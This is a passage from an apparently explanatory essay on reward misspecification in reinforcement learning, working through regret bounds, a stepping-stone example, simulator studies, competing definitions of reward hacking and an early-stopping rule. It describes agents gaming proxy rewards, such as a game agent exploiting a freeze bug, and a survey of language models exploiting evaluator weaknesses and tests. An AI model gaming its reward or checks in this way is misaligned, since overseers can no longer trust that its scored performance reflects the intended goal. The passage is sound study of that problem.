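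In most problems, regret falls much further below the worst-case ceiling than it does in the two-room example. In the delivery robot example, with each minute treated as a step, fast driving burns 3 units of energy a minute, so the reward is wrong by at most 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 in any step. No delivery lasts longer than 10 minutes. With 10 steps in place of 1/(1 − γ), the ceiling is 2 × 10 × 2.4 = 48, nearly ten times the actual regret. This ceiling combines the fast policy's energy use per minute with the slow policy's duration, though no policy has both. The factor of 2 allows for a proxy that overstates the energy penalty for one policy and understates it for another, but this proxy understates it for every policy.

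The worst-case ceiling is also loose in the environment where Barreto and colleagues tested their method. An agent moves through four rooms, picking up objects of three classes on the way to a goal, with γ = 0.95. If the reward for one class is wrong by 0.1 and φ_max is 1, the ceiling is 2 × 0.1/0.05 = 4. But this formula doesn't account for objects running out. There are only 12, and the agent can pick up each of them once per episode, so the weight term in the two-line bound can't exceed 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, even if every object belongs to the affected class.

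It also makes no allowance for errors that leave the choice of action alone. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, trained four kinds of agent on a grid of 3 by 4 squares and tested them with step penalties and levels of randomness they had not met before. They recorded the average error in each agent's value estimates and the share of states in which it chose the optimal action. The agents that had only ever trained with one step penalty had the worst value estimates of the four, with an average error of 0.263, yet they chose correctly in 91.3% of states, the second-best result. Agents that had trained with only one level of randomness had a smaller error, 0.186, and chose correctly less often, in 86.8% of states. An error that raises or lowers the values of all the actions together doesn't change which is highest. (The share of correct choices isn't regret,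 though. One wrong step beside the square with the −1 reward could cost more than several elsewhere.)

Nikulski and colleagues also extend Theorem 2 to agents whose environment has changed along with the reward. One of the new terms contains 1/(1 − γ)³, which is 8,000 at γ = 0.95. At that discount factor, once their measure of the environmental change passes 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 2, the term exceeds the largest loss any policy could have, so the guarantee is true but not much use.

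### A reward for the stepping stone

The bounds so far have mostly overstated the loss. The intermediate-state example in Van Roy's lecture notes seems to suggest the opposite, because a small error there ruins the policy completely. It comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) and is small enough to work through in full.

As before, the intermediate state, or stepping stone, has a true reward of −1 and the goal has a reward of M. The long wait happens in a third state, where the reward is 0 and each attempt to move on succeeds with probability p.

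Marklund and colleagues illustrate the example with p = 1/15 and M = 20. A round trip then takes 17 steps on average: 15 of waiting, one on the stepping stone and one at the goal. The total reward per trip is 20 − 1 = 19, or 1.12 per step, and no policy does better. Now suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except on the stepping stone.

| Proxy reward on the stepping stone | Proxy average, round trips | Proxy average, staying on the stone | Proxy-optimal policy | True average |
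|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 1.12 | −1 | Round trips | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.24 | 1 | Round trips | 1.12 |
| 1.2 | 1.247 | 1.2 | Round trips | 1.12 |
| 1.3 | 1.253 | 1.3 | Stay for ever | −1 |

The two policies tie when the proxy reward at the stepping stone is 1.25. Just above that, the agent walks to the stepping stone and never leaves, which gives the lowest possible true average. The paper's illustration uses a proxy reward of M/20, which keeps the agent there only if p is below 1/19. With p = 1/15 and M = 20, that reward is 1, slightly below the 1.25 threshold.

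Few designers would write down 1.3 by accident. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with a more natural route to it, in which the proxy mixes up how good a state is in itself with how good it is as a place to be heading from. By the second measure, which they call value, the stepping stone is worth 16.8 more than the waiting state, and the goal 18.9 more. So the state with the lowest reward has almost the highest value. A proxy made of 87% true reward and 13% value puts the stepping stone at about 1.3, and the agent stays there. They prove that any fixed share of value will do this, however small, if M is large enough and p small enough. (For a share of 1%, the conditions in their proof are M above 90,000 and p below 1/300.)

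Learning a reward from human choices can produce an even stronger mixture. Suppose people compare short clips of behaviour and prefer the one that leaves the agent in a more promising position. The standard learning method assumes they judge only the rewards collected during the clip. Marklund and colleagues show that with unlimited data, and clips that each show a single move from the same starting state, the learned reward is the value itself, up to a constant. At p = 1/15, the agent then stays on the stepping stone whenever M exceeds about 1.08.

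Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on a learned reward stopped at the top of the ladder and stayed there. This comparison is informal. The theorem about small shares covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that a reward learned in practice would ever be an exact mixture of reward and value.

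### Why the bounds still hold

When the objective is an average per step, the feature totals become the shares of time spent in each state. The best policy spends 1/17 of its time on the stepping stone and the trained policy spends all of it there, a difference of 16/17. A proxy reward of 1.3 for the stepping stone is off by 2.3, since the true reward is −1. The two-line ceiling is therefore 2.3 × 16/17 = 2.16, and the worst-case ceiling, converted to an average, is 2 × 2.3 = 4.6. The actual regret is 1.12 − (−1) = 2.12, which is below both ceilings and within 0.04 of the two-line one.

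An error of 2.3 is large compared with 1.12, the best average reward per step that any policy can achieve. The error is only 11.5% of the reward of 20 at the goal, but the agent can collect that 20 only once every 17 steps, while it can collect the stepping stone's reward at every step.

It is safer to compare errors with the gap between the best and worst achievable averages than with the best average alone, because adding a constant to every reward shifts the best average but not the gap. Here the gap is 2.12, which is smaller than the error in a single weight.

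The contrast can be arbitrarily extreme. With M = 1,000 and p = 1/1,000, the best average is still about 1, and the agent still gets stuck once the stepping stone's proxy reward passes about 1. The error needed is about 2, which is only 0.2% of the largest reward. Both bounds are in units of reward, so they don't imply that an agent with an error of 0.2% of the largest reward will lose only 0.2% of what it could have earned.

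### What makes a small error harmless

The loss depends first on the distance to the nearest switching weight, which can differ greatly between raising and lowering the weight. The stepping stone's true reward is −1. Raising it by 2.25 in the proxy brings the agent to the threshold for staying there for ever. Lowering it has no effect until −20, so a penalty fifteen times too severe loses no true value. At −20, round trips stop being worthwhile and the agent prefers to remain in the waiting state.

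That distance depends on how much the agent can achieve. If M stays at 20 but the agent succeeds in leaving the waiting state half the time it tries, a round trip takes 4 steps instead of 17. The best average rises from 1.12 to 4.75, and the tie moves from 1.25 to 6.67. The proxy reward of 1.3, which caused a severe loss before, now makes no difference, although the error and the largest reward haven't changed.

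Once a weight has passed a switching point, the loss depends on how far apart the feature totals are. Suppose p is back at 1/15 and the stepping stone gives way after two steps, so the agent can linger for only one extra step before going on to the goal. With a proxy reward of 1.3, it lingers, and its round trip takes 18 steps and earns 18, a true average of 1.00 instead of 1.12. The same wrong weight that reduced true reward by 2.12 per step now reduces it by 0.12, because the agent can't do much more of what the proxy over-rewards.

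A longer horizon multiplies a loss that recurs at every step, and it can also determine whether the agent goes wrong at all. In the original example, suppose the stepping stone has a proxy reward of 2 and later rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.9, staying there forever has a proxy value of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while moving on and making round trips has a proxy value of 28.7, so the agent goes to the goal. With γ = 0.99, staying has a proxy value of 200 and round trips only 146, so the agent stays. Staying lowers its true value, measured from the stepping stone, from 126 to −100, a regret of 226 that a test with γ = 0.9 would not have revealed.

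## Wrong weights compared with missing or mismeasured goals

The delivery robot's designers rewarded the right things and measured them correctly, but used the wrong weight. Correcting the weight fixes this mistake completely. With other mistakes, such as omitting or mismeasuring a goal, there may be no weight that works.

### Three kinds of reward error

Besides misweighting, Pan and colleagues distinguish two types of reward error. In an ontological error, the reward uses the wrong quantity to represent a goal, as when traffic engineers who want short commutes reward high average speed. In a scope error, the reward measures a goal over too small an area or too short a time. If a city monitors only its highways because monitoring every road costs too much, it may push congestion onto local streets.

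A higher average speed can mean a longer commute for some drivers. Suppose nine cars are on a highway and a tenth is waiting to join. If it merges, the others slow down and all ten drive at 20 metres per second. If it never merges, nine cars drive at 25 and one stands still, so the average rises to 22.5, but the tenth driver never completes the commute. A reward for average speed therefore favours keeping the tenth car off the highway, whatever positive weight the reward carries.

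A scope error can do the same to the delivery robot. Suppose its energy meter covers the drive motor but not the cooling fan, which uses nothing at slow speed, 0.5 units at normal speed and 7 units at fast speed. The meter then records 2, 4.5 and 5 units instead of 2, 5 and 12. With the correct weight of 1, the proxy costs are 12, 10.5 and 9, so the robot drives fast. Raising the weight doesn't help, because fast driving has the lowest proxy cost at any weight below 2 and slow driving has the lowest at any weight above 2. The robot therefore never chooses normal driving, which is the best policy. If the meter had instead missed half the energy at every speed, the effect would have been the same as using a weight of 0.5, and the robot would still have chosen normal driving.

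Whether a reward error is a misweighting or another type depends on which quantities count as goals. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, any reward function is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. On that long list of features, every reward error is a misweighting, including the one in Marklund and colleagues' stepping-stone example. Pan and colleagues' types are useful because designers work with a short list of goals, such as time and energy, and can only adjust the weights on that list. Researchers still use these types, as in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

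### Leaving a goal out

Omitting a goal gives it a weight of zero, which for the delivery robot is no worse than a weight of 0.28.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that leaving out a goal can do far more harm than giving it the wrong weight. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot receives a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

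If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome need not be bad, since the minimum may be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the person's loss has no limit:

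- For any level of satisfaction, the achievable states that reach it form a bounded set. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad.
- At least one missing attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.
- The robot pushes the proxy all the way to its highest achievable value, or raises it forever if there is no highest value.

The vehicle that can choose any speed shows how this happens. If its reward leaves out energy, going faster always earns a higher reward. At a speed of 100, the true cost is about 5,000, compared with 1.5 at the best speed. Going faster than the best speed can save at most one unit of time, but it can use any amount of energy.

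The theorem covers missing goals but not goals with too little weight. With an energy weight a million times too small, the vehicle settles at a speed of 100, and the loss is enormous but finite. With an energy weight of zero, the vehicle never stops accelerating.

The bounded-set condition matters too. Suppose the person values two attributes equally and the robot can exchange one for the other at a constant one-to-one rate. A robot rewarded only for the first attribute will convert all of the second into it, and the person loses nothing. Losses grow without limit when each further gain is worth less than the one before, or requires giving up more of something else.

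Even in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration, the loss is milder than in their theorem. A recommender system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Optimizing a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and leaves the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this as a case that meets the theorem's conditions, but the limit on the sum of squares keeps the loss from growing further, because pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

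They also prove that a proxy can safely omit goals if the robot keeps the missing attributes exactly unchanged, because every gain on the proxy is then a true gain. This is hard to do when nobody knows which attributes are missing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the paper among works on a different remedy, limiting how hard the agent optimises.

### The simulator study of 2022

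Pan and colleagues tested all three types of error. They built nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments, trained agents on the proxies, and scored the agents on a true reward.

In the traffic environment, a policy controlled the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joined a highway or where four lanes narrowed to one. In the COVID environment, it tightened, loosened or maintained social-distancing rules each day for a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose environment, it chose an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment was the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

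The main experiment varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. The table gives the results.

| Environment | Error in the proxy | Type, according to Pan and colleagues | True reward fell as agents grew | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
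| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalty on health costs too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
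| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

True reward fell in one of the four misweightings and in four of the five other errors. In four of the five declines, behaviour changed abruptly at some network size, with proxy reward jumping and true reward dropping sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

When traffic agents were trained on average speed, small networks merged their cars onto the highway and slowed traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving, as the ten-car example suggests. In the COVID environment, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before infections were visible. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward also penalized the political harm of strict rules during an apparently mild outbreak.

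In the glucose environment, the true objective reflected a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall.

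The Riverraid agents with the shooting penalty show that a wrong reward can help. The penalty was meant to produce a plane that survived without firing, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks did fire less, but they flew better and lived longer, and they collected points for passing checkpoints. (Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it was perfectly safe.)

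Pan and colleagues also varied three other aspects of ability, each in one environment:

- **Training time, in Riverraid:** with too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.
- **Precision of actions, in traffic:** agents that could set their acceleration more finely earned about the same proxy reward and less true reward.
- **Quality of observations, in COVID:** with more random testing of the population, proxy reward showed no clear change and true reward fell slightly.

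### What the nine cases can support

The comparison favors misweighting, with a "yes" rate of one in four against four in five, but it covers only nine proxies. If the five "yes" results had been assigned to the proxies at random, the four misweightings would have received at most one of them one time in six. The classification of one proxy is also debatable, because leaving out political cost gives it a weight of zero. If we count that as a misweighting, the rates become two in five and three in four.

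Pan and colleagues also built the proxies by hand, choosing how far to shift each weight. A different shift could have landed on the other side of a switching weight. Their nine examples can show that a type of error is sometimes harmful, but not how often it is harmful in rewards engineers write for real work.

An agent could do badly at every size and still count as a "no" in Pan and colleagues' table, so a "no" doesn't mean that regret was zero. For example, the table lists the underweighted-movement proxy in Riverraid as harmless, yet it is the proxy on which longer training reduced the true reward.

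Their data on individual policies support the same conclusion. For a separate test of methods for detecting bad policies, one of the three researchers labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards, and dropped the ambiguous ones. The researcher labelled 7 of 10 policies "problematic" in one set of misweighted traffic policies and 9 of 12 in the other, although the main table marks one of the two traffic misweightings as harmless. The labels were relative, so they don't measure regret either, but many policies could clearly still be poor without a downward trend.

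### When is misweighting reward hacking?

Two attempts to define reward hacking more precisely than Pan and colleagues did give different answers for a misweighted robot.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare how two reward functions rank policies. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

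where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's values under the two rewards. If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and an improvement on the proxy can never be a step down on the true objective.

Unhackability is a demanding standard. With an energy weight of 0.5, the delivery robot learns to drive at normal speed and has no regret. But slow and fast driving have proxy costs of 11 and 10, and true costs of 12 and 16. The proxy is hackable because the two rewards rank these speeds in opposite orders. For the three speeds alone, the proxy is unhackable only if the weight is between 0.6 and 4/3.

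If the robot may also mix speeds at random, every wrong weight is hackable. With a weight of 0.9, only 10% too low, driving fast on a quarter of trips and normally on the rest has a proxy cost of 11.575, compared with 11.8 for always driving slowly. The true costs are 12.25 and 12, so slow driving is better. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that, when all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if it or the true reward rates them all equally. Values are linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, so whenever two rewards point in different directions, some small change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

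For a finite list of policies, they prove that a less trivial unhackable proxy always exists. The proof gradually rotates the reward until two policies tie. An energy weight of 0.6 is such a proxy for the robot, because slow and fast tie there and no pair has reversed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only slow and normal driving, for example, a proxy can only keep their order, reverse it or tie them.

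A hackable proxy can thus be harmless, and an unhackable one can still produce a pseudo-optimal policy. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the proxy omits the kitchen, no two sets of rooms swap places in the ranking, so the proxy is unhackable. But a robot that cleans only the attic and bedroom already has the highest possible proxy score, and its regret is 1. (Omit the bedroom as well and the proxy becomes hackable, since it ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together.)

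Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition counts a reversal between two terrible policies, which a trained agent would never use, as much as one at the top of the ranking. They suggest ignoring reversals that change the true value by less than some tolerance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) repeats the main criticism, that one can't tell from hackability whether the policy an agent ends up with is beneficial or harmful.

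### Judging by an existing policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, want a definition of reward hacking that excludes absurd proxies and sets a threshold for bad results. Training an agent on the opposite of the true reward would lower the true reward, but they wouldn't call that hacking, because nobody would consider it a reasonable proxy. They also wouldn't necessarily call a mediocre result hacking just because a better one was possible.

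They use a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning, for both purposes. A proxy qualifies if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement is consistent with Pan and colleagues' simulator results, in which proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases they checked, including some where larger agents did worse.

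The two definitions give different results in the delivery robot example. Suppose each delivery is one action and the robot replaces drivers who already divide their trips between two speeds. In each row of the table, both rewards rank the drivers' two speeds the same way, so the correlation is 1.

| Energy weight in the proxy | Existing driving | True cost of existing driving | Trained robot | True cost of trained robot | Regret | Hackable (Skalse and colleagues) | Hacking (Laidlaw and colleagues) |
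|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Half slow, half normal | 11.5 | Fast | 16 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | Half slow, half normal | 11.5 | Normal | 11 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1.5 | Half normal, half fast | 13.5 | Slow | 12 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1.5 | 90% normal, 10% fast | 11.5 | Slow | 12 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

With a weight of 1.5, the robot drives too slowly and is pseudo-optimal. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the proxy is hackable because it ranks slow driving above normal driving. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, whether the robot is hacking depends on the drivers it replaces, even though its reward and regret stay the same. It isn't hacking if those drivers speed on half their trips, because it saves the equivalent of 1.5 minutes per delivery, but it is hacking if they speed on only 10% of them.

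The base-policy definition can show whether training made things worse, but not how much better they could have been. It also doesn't always apply. If the existing drivers split their trips between slow and normal, the 1.5 weight ranks those two speeds in the wrong order, so the correlation is −1 and the proxy doesn't qualify. The definition then doesn't cover the robot, even though its true cost has risen from 11.5 to 12.

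Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. Three came from Pan and colleagues' traffic, COVID and glucose simulators, one was a language model trained on a learned reward, and one was a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestricted training on the proxy produced less true reward than the base policy. In the COVID environment, where the proxy left out political cost, true reward fell from −12.3 to −29.6.

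They also trained agents with a penalty for straying from the base policy. In the COVID environment, the most successful version of the penalty raised true reward to −10.2, which by their definition prevented hacking, but agents trained directly on the true reward reached −2.7. The penalised agents weren't proxy-optimal, because they were also trained to limit the penalty, but they show that a policy can avoid reward hacking and still be far from the best one.

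In their glucose environment, Laidlaw and colleagues treat the patient's health as the true objective and a reward that favours saving money on insulin as the proxy. Pan and colleagues reverse these roles. Neither choice is a mistake, but an agent that counts as misaligned in one paper could be doing what the designers in the other paper want. Similarly, weights can be called wrong only once someone has decided what the true trade-off is.

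*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the base-policy definition and proves that its corrected rewards avoid hacking in that sense. It describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies a harm that neither definition covers. A bad output with a middling proxy reward can slow learning by keeping the agent near it, even if the best output still has the highest proxy reward.

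*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language and multimodal models, classifies hacks by what the model exploits: surface features of its output, shortcuts in its reasoning, weaknesses of the evaluator, or the tools and tests around it. This classification helps with finding a hack but not always with repairing the reward. Long-winded answers come under surface features whether the reward gives too much weight to completeness, which users do want, or uses length as a measure of quality. Lowering a weight fixes the first problem, but the second needs a better measure.

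## How the agent's ability changes the loss

A faulty reward does no harm until the agent finds a policy that scores well on it and badly on the true objective. As in the delivery robot example, poor learning can limit the harm from a wrong weight. The loss therefore depends on optimisation strength, which is how thoroughly the agent's training and abilities let it search for policies with a high proxy reward. Karwowski and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". On this view, raising the proxy reward improves the true objective at first but worsens it past some point.

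### First waste, then trade-offs

An untrained robot takes detours and brakes hard, which wastes both time and energy. It might need 11 minutes and 6 units of energy per delivery. The weights hardly matter while the robot is still cutting this waste, because doing so helps with both goals. Once the waste is gone, the robot can save time only by using more energy, and with a weight of 0.2 it will use a lot.

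| Stage of training | Minutes | Energy units | Proxy cost (energy weight 0.2) | True cost (energy weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11 | 6 | 12.2 | 17 |
| Waste removed (normal) | 6 | 5 | 7.0 | 11 |
| Fully trained (fast) | 4 | 12 | 6.4 | 16 |

The last stage lowers the proxy cost by 0.6 and raises the true cost by 5.

If we plot minutes against energy again, the untrained robot is at (11, 6), inside the achievable set. The direction that lowers the proxy cost fastest saves five minutes for every unit of energy saved, and it leads from there to the corner for normal driving. No policy lies beyond that corner in that direction. The robot can still lower its proxy cost by turning and following the edge of the set up to fast driving, but the true cost rises along this edge.

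Turning can also lower the true cost. With a weight of 0.5, the same robot would reach the edge between slow and normal at 7.2 minutes and 4.1 units, cutting its true cost from 17 to 11.3. It would then follow the edge to normal, where its true cost would be 11.

### Occupancy measures and the angle between rewards

Karwowski and colleagues give the same account for any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. In place of minutes and energy they use the policy's occupancy measure, its list of discounted action frequencies. The entry for state s and action a is

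$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s,\;a_t=a \mid \pi).$$

The policy's value is the sum of the list's entries, each multiplied by the reward for its state and action. The list also determines what the policy does in every state it visits, so one can study these points instead of the policies.

A reward function is a list of the same length, so it can be drawn as an arrow in the same space. Part of the arrow may point in a direction in which policies cannot differ. For example, if the agent runs forever with discounting, a constant bonus at every step adds the same amount to every policy's value. Karwowski and colleagues remove that part by projecting the arrow onto the directions in which policies can differ. They then measure how far apart two rewards are by the angle between their projected arrows. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in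 the same order.

In the drawing of minutes and energy, the true weights (1, 1) and the proxy weights (1, 0.2) are 33.7° apart, but this angle depends on the units on the axes. If designers change the energy unit and convert the weight to match, the reward for each action stays the same, and so does the angle between the two full reward lists.

Steepest ascent is an idealised training process that always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the achievable set, it moves parallel to the projected proxy arrow, so the true reward also rises if the angle between that arrow and the true reward is below 90°. When the path meets a boundary, it continues along the boundary in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

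The true reward can fall there only if the proxy's angle to the true reward is larger than its angle to the boundary's perpendicular. For the robot, the edge from normal to fast is perpendicular to the weights (1, 2/7), because those two speeds tie at the switching weight 2/7. The proxy is 4.6° from that direction and 33.7° from the true weights.

In a larger problem, the path turns at one boundary after another, and the true reward can start falling at any turn. Later turns are riskier because, as Karwowski and colleagues prove, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. In the robot's drawing, this gain is 1.02 while the robot removes waste and 0.08 on the way from normal to fast. When the gain is as small as 0.08, the path runs almost at right angles to the proxy arrow, so the true reward can fall even if the two rewards disagree only slightly.

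The analysis so far assumes a fixed achievable set, but some improvements in ability change the set, which can increase or reduce the loss. The sprint mode described earlier gave the robot a new way to waste energy. A more efficient motor that cut the energy use of fast driving from 12 units to 6 would lower its penalty under the true reward to 10. Driving fast would then be the best policy under both rewards, so the wrong weight would cause no loss.

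### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues ran a large experiment in 2023 to see how common the rise and fall is in small artificial environments. They used grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, some with a cliff along one side, branching trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states, among others. For each environment they drew two reward functions at random and took one as the true reward. They then made ten proxies by mixing in more and more of the other.

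They varied optimisation strength by changing how randomly the agent acted. In one version, the agent received a bonus for unpredictable actions, and they reduced this bonus in steps. In the other, the probability of choosing an action grew exponentially with the action's value, and they increased the growth rate in steps. A "stronger" agent in this experiment therefore acts less randomly, but it does not model its surroundings any better, unlike the larger networks that Pan and colleagues compared.

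The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the effect is common but not universal.

That percentage doesn't apply to a robot with a wrong energy penalty. Mixing in a random reward gave the proxies separate errors in many individual states, rather than wrong weights on a few named goals. The figure also depends on how the researchers drew the rewards and how many proxies were close to the true reward. As in Pan and colleagues' study, a proxy can leave regret without causing the true reward to fall.

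The patterns within the data are probably more useful than the headline number. When Karwowski and colleagues varied one property at a time, proxies at a larger angle from the true reward tended to produce larger falls (a correlation of 0.29) that began earlier (−0.34). Agents that gave more weight to the distant future had slightly larger falls (only 0.07). The number of states made no detectable difference, which gives no reason to expect the problem to fade in larger environments, but even the largest ones tested were tiny compared with real applications.

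Some evidence comes from language models. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) trained a language model against a learned reward and scored it on the "gold standard" reward from which the proxy had been learned. The gold-standard score rose and then fell, but it fell less sharply when the proxy came from a larger model or more data. The language model in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments also ended up with less true reward than its base policy. Both studies used a proxy learned from data, so neither isolates the effect of a wrong weight.

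### Stopping before the fall

If the trouble starts at a turn, one remedy is to stop training there. Designers can't see the true reward fall, but they can see how much proxy reward each change of policy brings. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop at the first policy π_i for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1\rVert.$$

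The left side of the inequality is the proxy gain from the next training step, divided by the distance the policy moves. On the right, MR₁ is the projected proxy arrow, and θ is the largest angle the designers think could separate the proxy from the true reward. If the inequality holds, taking the step would provably lower at least one reward within that angle of the proxy; otherwise, it would lower none of them.

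For the robot, we can use distances in the drawing. With θ at 33.7°, the right side is 0.57. Removing waste gains 1.02 per unit of distance, so training continues. Moving from normal to fast gains only 0.08 per unit, so training stops at normal, with no regret. Any θ above 4.6° gives the same result. If the designers were too confident and set θ at 4°, the right side would be 0.07, training would continue to fast, and they would lose the full 5. Overestimating θ preserves the guarantee, and its only drawback is that training may stop sooner than necessary.

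The guarantee can reduce true reward because the rule protects against every reward within the angle, including ones the designers don't have. If 0.2 had been the right weight, stopping at normal would have lost 0.6 in reward per delivery. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but gave up a lot of true reward.

| Environment | Average true reward lost by stopping | Median |
|---|---|---|
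| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

(These figures are for agents with the bonus for unpredictability. The other method gave similar ones.)

About four runs in five had no fall to prevent, which makes losses this large less surprising. Even in the runs that did have one, stopping early often lost more than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to those runs and found that the rule breaks even when it prevents a fall of about 21% of the range between the worst and best true values, though the fit is loose (R² = 0.23). The losses were smaller when the angle was small. The researchers recommend the rule mainly for cases where avoiding a fall matters more than performance.

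In a less wasteful version, the designers would pause training at the stopping point, gather more information about the true reward to narrow down θ, and then resume. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this procedure ends at the truly optimal policy if the estimates keep improving, but the hard part is obtaining those better estimates.

One reader of the forum post in which Karwowski and colleagues introduced the paper objected that the rule would probably stop training too early to be useful. In a Mario game with a reward for moving right, early training also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so the reader asked whether the rule would have to allow for a true reward that favours pits. Someone replied that a bound on the angle can exclude rewards so different from the proxy. That seems right to me in theory, but all the difficulty then lies in finding the bound.

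Another reader argued that the central problem is generalisation. When Soviet factories were rewarded for the number of nails they made, they made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Counting nails had been a reasonable measure until the factories changed what they made, and then it was not even approximately right. One of the paper's contributors replied that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, so two rewards can look close under ordinary behaviour and still have a large angle between them. Designers who estimate the angle from ordinary behaviour may therefore set θ much too low. Misweighting is easier to handle because the designers know which features are involved and can, at least in a small model, calculate the angle for every weight they consider plausible.

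A third objection, which the experiments do not address, was that reinforcement learning on language models is probably very different from steepest ascent through a set of occupancy measures.

### When a different reward helps

In the cases so far, the designers would have done best to train on the true reward if they had known it. With a limited agent, even the true reward may not be the best one to train on. Singh, Lewis and colleagues approached this problem through evolution in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Animals explore and play from a very early age, before they can have learned that doing so is useful, probably because such behaviour helped their ancestors reproduce. An animal's evolutionary success is measured by reproduction, but it has evolved to find other things rewarding.

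Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, applied the idea to designers. The true reward is for judging the agent, and the designers may choose another reward for training it. The best choice is

$$R^{*}=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{true return of agent } G \text{ when it uses reward } R\bigr],$$

where 𝓡 is the set of rewards under consideration. If that set includes the true reward, the best choice can't do worse than the true reward does. The answer depends on the agent as well as the task, and an agent with no limits has nothing to gain, because it already does as well as possible with the true reward.

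In Sorg's main example, an agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. It can eat a worm immediately, for a true reward of 0.04, or carry it to the other corner as bait and eat a fish, for a true reward of 1. Fishing is much harder to learn, because the agent has to cross the grid without eating its bait. The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for each action in each state, and it acts at random 10% of the time.

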